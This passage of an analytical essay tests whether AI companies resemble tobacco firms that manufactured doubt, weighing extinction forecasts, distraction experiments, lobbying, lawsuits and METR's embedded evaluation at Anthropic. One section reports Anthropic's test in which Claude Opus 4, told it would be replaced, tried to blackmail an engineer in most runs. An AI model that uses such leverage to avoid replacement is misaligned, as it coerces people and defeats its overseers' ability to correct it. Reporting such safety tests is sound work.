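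Those judgements vary widely. In a long forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting other events, gave 0.38%. A track record on ordinary questions would not show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never reports a figure below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse. Someone could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for an entire career without it affecting their score noticeably.

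This is a serious argument against using such probabilities to justify burdensome rules, and it has nothing to do with denying harm for profit. Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should still act, by choosing policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible. But they also say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As one reader replied beneath the essay, if nobody can forecast the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

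Much of the dispute is about who should bear the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to restrict a technology. Casper and colleagues think that rule favours whoever controls the information. They end by quoting S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later turned against the company's campaign: "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

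### Alarm as a strategy

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, thinks AI executives have reversed the tobacco strategy. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) starts from the cigarette makers' 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel and their call for more research. He argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophes instead of disputing the evidence of present harm. In his view, this makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and presents the companies as the only ones able to control what they have built. He thanks Robert Proctor, among others, for help with the article, but the thesis is his own.

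Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. Policy documents from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, but none of them observed it. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. By September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the statement's words. In the same speech she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Kayser-Bril says that within months she was pushing to weaken the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

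The sequence fits Kayser-Bril's account, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and a sudden jump in what AI could do would have alarmed politicians and executives alike. The EU passed the AI Act in March 2024, so if the alarm was meant to stop the law, it failed. Kayser-Bril doesn't claim to have found a plan. He thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than agreed on it in secret. He does cite a precedent for Musk, who he says promoted the hyperloop, a largely theoretical transport system, to stop a high-speed railway in California. Even if he is right about that, the example involves only one executive and a product other than AI.

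Many people who fear AI have no product to sell. According to *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a blog post answering the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the theory behind this fear, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before technology executives did. Casper and Krueger also take extreme risks seriously, and they want more regulation of AI companies. *Nature*'s editors complained as early as 2023 about talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts in a reply to them. Such complaints often assume that the fear began in Silicon Valley.

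However, the companies could still be at fault even if the fear is sincere. Like the propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model, a company could amplify sincere warnings because they serve its interests. To show that a company had done this, critics would need to know which warnings it promoted and why. So far, they have mostly inferred the motive from the fact that the company benefits.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people?

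Whatever the executives intended, the strategy Kayser-Bril describes works only if talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether it does in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All participants were American except in the second experiment, where half were British.

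Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI's catastrophic risks, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter, though not every experiment asked all three questions.

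The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and of its capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. Distraction would have lowered the second rating. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so.

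In one exception, from the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (5.1% against 5%). The third experiment, which was larger, with 4,800 people, found no such effect. Their rating was 0.11 points *higher*, a difference easily small enough to be due to chance. Together, the experiments are good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes readers forget about bias or lost jobs.

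The experiments do not show whether years of such headlines would have an effect, and they did not test politicians. Legislatures have limited time and research funders have limited budgets, so attention to one danger could displace attention to another in these institutions, even if ordinary readers can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

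*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the distraction argument step by step. For example, someone who thinks that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment has to show that the talk caused the investment, since ChatGPT could have caused both. They then have to show that the extra investment made anyone neglect current harms. Companies have their own reasons to attend to those harms because they can damage a company's brand.

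Alarm may also be a poor way to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. This counts against the idea that such warnings have captured the public. A cynic could reply that a company might prefer a frightening message that leads nobody to demand anything.

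### Counting tactics in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines regulatory capture, in which regulators or lawmakers come to serve the industry they oversee instead of the public. The researchers listed 27 mechanisms that can lead to it, such as lobbying, political donations, and officials moving into jobs at companies they used to regulate. They don't choose between doubt and alarm. Their list includes both "undermining risks/harms", which means hiding or minimising them, and "hyping technologies", which means promoting AI's capabilities without evidence. They then read 100 news articles and recorded 249 instances of these mechanisms.

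The number depends heavily on the readers' judgement. Two members of the team read each article separately. They listed the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. In one case, a reader had counted a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a defence start-up as economic coercion of a government, but the team decided that only explicit threats should count. Discussion is a reasonable way to settle such cases, but another team using the same list could easily have reached a different total.

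The results also depend on the choice of articles. The team took 25 from a collection that researchers had shared because the articles concerned capture or regulation. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of four political events, including the first global AI summit and the final negotiations over the AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the shared articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and officials changing sides appeared in 24% and 5%. The combined total is therefore a poor guide to how common any tactic is in the news, let alone in the world. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Many of the 27 mechanisms, such as sponsoring a conference, are also legal and ordinary, and may not influence any regulator.

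The study is more useful as evidence of the arguments companies and governments make. Birhane and colleagues found 11 recurring justifications in the articles. The two most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles) and that it creates red tape (15%). None of the 11 was that AI might end civilisation, even though the Reuters sample included the months around the 2023 summit, when talk of extinction peaked. The closest was an argument for self-regulation, and it was rare. The list of mechanisms has no separate entry for exaggerating danger, so the people reading the articles may have overlooked some alarm. Still, the industry's arguments in these articles mostly resemble those of other industries that oppose regulation.

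### Doubt and alarm together

A company can dispute one harm and warn about another without contradicting itself. Kayser-Bril gives the example of a March 2026 trial over whether social media products are addictive, in which experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence against the products was too weak. He says that companies make an exception for AI, but some AI investors do ask for more evidence about it. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wrote in 2024 that governments should not depart from existing rules until they understand the added risks of AI.

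The message can also vary with the audience. In 2023, while executives were warning the public about extinction, technology companies were lobbying in Brussels to weaken the AI Act. Birhane and colleagues cite documents obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying. The group describes years of direct pressure and "covert groups" that reduced the companies' safety obligations. The warnings and the lobbying may have come from different companies, but the industry as a whole did both.

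By 2025 the industry was putting money into reassurance. Birhane and colleagues report that Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had backed new super PACs, American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The backers pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies" and a favourable view of AI. The New York Times, cited by Birhane and colleagues, put Silicon Valley's pledges to such groups at $200 million that August. Meta also spent millions on advertisements presenting data centres as good for farming towns in Iowa and New Mexico.

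Brockman's part in this is awkward for OpenAI because its chief executive had signed the statement on extinction two years earlier. The company may never have meant its warnings to lead to strict rules, as Kayser-Bril suspects, or its leaders may have changed their minds or disagreed with one another. The pledges don't show which explanation is right, but none of the campaign spending that Birhane and colleagues describe paid for warnings about catastrophe.

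## The case against the parallel

For nearly half a century, cigarette makers gave the public the same message, that nobody had proved smoking caused disease. AI companies have no shared message. Within about three years, some of them or their leaders have warned of human extinction, lobbied against safety rules and backed political groups that promote a favourable view of AI. The two industries' products also differ greatly, and researchers know far less about the harms of AI than they knew about the harms of smoking by 1964.

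### Many harms, at different stages of proof

Cigarette makers mainly disputed a single finding, that smoking causes lung cancer, and the evidence for it was unusually clear. The Surgeon General's 1964 report put the average male smoker's risk of the disease at nine to ten times a non-smoker's. Researchers could see an effect of that size by comparing large groups of smokers with non-smokers. "AI" covers chatbots, face recognition, hiring software and models that nobody has built yet. Its suggested harms range from bad tax advice to human extinction, which researchers can't study by comparing groups.

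Harms already under way can also be hard to measure. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that it is much easier to point to a person's death than to show that Facebook's recommendation algorithm damages democracy. They add that technology companies often supply a tool that somebody else uses, as when a police force buys face recognition. AI products also change quickly, so a careful study of one model's effects may come out after the company has replaced it. For these reasons, someone who says that the evidence on an AI risk is thin may be right.

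Defenders of the comparison can reply that a company can deceive people about a risk before the science is settled. Judge Kessler found that the cigarette makers did this by denying what they privately acknowledged. An AI company could do the same with a risk that scientists still argue about. This is a good reply, but it makes the defenders' job harder, because they have to show what the company privately believed.

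The parallel also fits some harms better than others. The claim that chatbots encourage some users' delusions is about conversations that have already happened, and the logs still exist. A company that denied this claim would look more like a cigarette maker than would a company that doubted a forecast of human extinction. Even so, the logs can't establish what a user would have done without the chatbot. Doctors faced the same problem with any single smoker's tumour, and solved it by comparing smokers with non-smokers. AI companies hold most of the data needed to make a similar comparison for chatbots.

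### A useful product

Proctor wants governments to end the sale of cigarettes, and few people would miss their benefits. Few critics of AI companies want a similar ban on AI. Proctor uses AI himself. He and Akselrad built a tool for searching the tobacco archives that runs on Anthropic's model Claude. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that most people think large technology companies have done more good than harm, and they call their own analogy "both polarizing and imperfect".

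Benefits matter because they change how much harm a regulatory mistake does. Restricting cigarettes too severely deprives smokers of something most of them say they want to give up, while wrongly delaying an AI system that detects tumours may lead to deaths. An AI company that asks regulators to be careful can therefore be defending a public interest as well as its own, which cigarette makers could hardly claim.

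Abdalla and Abdalla have two reasons for using the comparison anyway. Historians have documented the tobacco industry so thoroughly that researchers can use its record to learn what to look for elsewhere. The comparison also helps with persuasion. Many fellow academics who read early drafts became defensive and couldn't see how funding might sway research. Readers engaged more critically after a mention of tobacco had primed what Abdalla and Abdalla call a "negative gut reaction".

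The first reason is sound, and it produced a useful list of things to check. The second seems riskier. People are disgusted by the tobacco industry because it lied and its customers died, but a count of research grants to computer scientists shows neither lies nor deaths. A reader persuaded by disgust may accept much more than the count supports.

Drug companies would make a fairer comparison. They sell useful products, yet medical researchers still worry about who pays for the trials. Google itself has accepted that a funder's interests can be a reason to question research. In 2017 it questioned a watchdog group's critical report on Google's academic funding because Oracle, which had an incentive to hurt Google, paid for the group's work. Abdalla and Abdalla's own proposals also allow for useful products. They find company money more acceptable for work on technical problems, and insist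 on financial independence only for people who study the technology's effects on society.

### Companies that publish bad news

AI companies publish findings that make their own products look dangerous, whereas Kessler found that the cigarette makers suppressed research that could have hurt them. In May 2025, Anthropic released a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Opus 4. The card described a test in which the model, placed in a fictional company, read emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few options besides blackmail, and in one version the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs.

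Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew the contrast in a 2025 interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*, when he warned that AI companies could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew about dangers and didn't talk about them. An executive's account of his own company's good conduct is weak evidence, and the published test results are better because rivals, journalists and regulators can use them against the company.

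One reply is that a frightening result is also an advertisement for a powerful model, as Kayser-Bril's account of alarm would suggest. That may be true of a model that attempts blackmail, which makes a good story, but it is less plausible for duller failures, such as wrong medical advice.

A more troublesome reply is that companies choose what to publish and how to word it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and judged that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version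 and calculated from one of its leading indicators that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. This is a fault, but a small one compared with the tobacco companies', whose private papers contradicted their public statements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supported the company's view that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders know about both disagreements only because Anthropic showed METR the private report and METR was free to publish its conclusions.

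### Proving intent without an archive

Critics of AI companies have nothing like the tobacco companies' private papers, but lawsuits may change that. If an American civil case survives its early stages, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents. Most of the tobacco files came out through this process, called discovery.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, sued OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main allegation is that the company made unfounded claims that harmful products were safe. The states say that ChatGPT promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also accuse the company of putting up a façade of safety, partly by pledging a larger share of its computing power to safety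 research and never fulfilling the pledge. The states coordinated the suits and used the same lawyers, and long passages are identical, so the eight complaints do not amount to eight separate investigations.

OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company pointed to its parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry and "not just one company". No court has yet decided whether the states' allegations are true.

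Zweifel-Keegan notes in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that the suits so far draw on a limited set of known evidence, such as chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts. Chat logs can show that harm occurred, but not what managers knew about it. One of Arizona's counts comes closer to agnotology. It alleges that OpenAI deceived by omission, hiding design choices that foster dependence, such as making the chatbot flattering and human-like. To prove this, Arizona would need to show what the designers intended, and the best evidence would be in the company's files.

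The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is also seeking documents. It has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand is about 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The FTC has also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from individuals at other AI companies. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Documents given to the FTC don't automatically become public, so historians could still have little to read after a long investigation.

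The lawsuits could also end without answering the question. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion in the middle of a trial over whether it had hidden or played down harm to minors, as reported in Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. If OpenAI also settles, no judge will rule on what it knew. If the states win, they may not have had to prove intent, because many consumer protection laws make a company liable for a misleading claim even if it didn't mean to mislead. Kessler went further in the tobacco case and found a scheme to defraud.

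Even a large archive might be less revealing than the tobacco companies' was. Managers at AI companies know the tobacco story, as Amodei's remark shows, so Akselrad and Proctor's warning about memos written for a future lawsuit applies more strongly to them. A careful manager may avoid writing anything like "doubt is our product", so an archive without such a sentence would be weak evidence of innocence.

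The suits also affect what companies choose to disclose. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face hack as evidence against it. That is fair, since a company shouldn't escape liability by confessing. But other companies will notice that a candid account of an accident can be used against them in court, and without a legal duty to report accidents, they have a reason to say less.

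### Outsiders inside the companies

A company could let independent people examine its private records without waiting for a court. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's and would publish their findings. The company says it can't release everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it wants outsiders to study the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

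METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows both the value and the limits of the arrangement. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

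Readers therefore get a verdict that they can't check. But unlike smokers in 1960, they know roughly where the gaps are. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it meant. Full publication would let more people interpret the evidence, but it might not settle the question.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR also has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but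 a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

Gyges wrote in September, before METR's two November reports. Those reports are some evidence that METR is independent, since it said publicly that Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold and that it had redacted key evidence. They don't settle the point about authority, because nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do if METR reached a conclusion that threatened a major product launch.

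Outsiders can't judge between the two accounts of the dismissals at OpenAI without the company's records. But if the three researchers are right that colleagues will now keep quiet, outside scrutiny will suffer too, because a few visiting evaluators can't read everything a large company produces and rely on its staff to tell them where to look.

### What would count against the charge?

Critics have accused AI companies of keeping quiet about dangers, casting doubt on them and exaggerating them. Different critics make these accusations, and none has to defend all three. But if silence, reassurance and alarm are all signs of manufactured ignorance, a company has no way to behave that would count in its favour, and its behaviour cannot be used to test whether the charge is true.

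One problem with the parallel is that the concept of agnotology is so broad. In the opening chapter of Proctor and Schiebinger's book, Proctor says that some ignorance is good. Courts keep certain facts from juries that could bias a verdict, privacy rights stop governments from knowing everything about their citizens, and limits on dangerous knowledge can be a form of "virtuous ignorance". A company that withholds instructions for making a weapon is also keeping people ignorant, and most people would approve. Calling a gap in knowledge agnotological is therefore not an accusation. Writers who borrow the tobacco example usually mean to accuse someone, so they need a narrower claim.

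The philosopher Martin Carrier, who edited *Science and the Production of Ignorance* (2020) with Janet Kourany, has proposed a way to identify such ploys without knowing anyone's motives. His test compares what a study's design could have shown with the conclusions people draw from it. One of his cases is bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics that may do harm by acting like the hormone oestrogen. Some industry studies used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen. Such a study would probably find no harm even if the chemical were dangerous, so anyone who presents it as evidence of safety is claiming too much. Readers can see this from the published paper, without leaked company documents.

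This test helps separate honest dissent from manufactured doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against extinction forecasts passes it because they don't claim that AI is safe. They seem to overreach, though, when they add that restrictions would probably increase the risk. Honest people overreach too, so failing the test shows that a claim is misleading but doesn't establish the motive behind it.

The states' case against OpenAI fits the same pattern. The states allege that the company called its products safe without testing them enough to know whether they were. A court could decide that claim by comparing OpenAI's marketing with its test records, without deciding what any executive intended.

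Carrier's test is less useful for questions that nobody studied. Most of the virology and genetics papers that the tobacco industry's Council funded would pass it, because each one claimed only what it had shown. The companies failed it when they pointed to those papers as proof that they were investigating smoking. An AI company that funds useful work on language models and claims nothing more for it would pass the test, and critics could object only to the structural ignorance the funding leaves.

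If the accusations are stated separately, each can be tested and could be shown to be false. If a company's own researchers sincerely share a doubt, the company has not manufactured it, and internal documents could show whether they do. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments have already produced evidence against the claim that warnings of catastrophe make people forget present harms. A critic who responds that the warnings distract legislators instead is making a different claim, which needs its own evidence.
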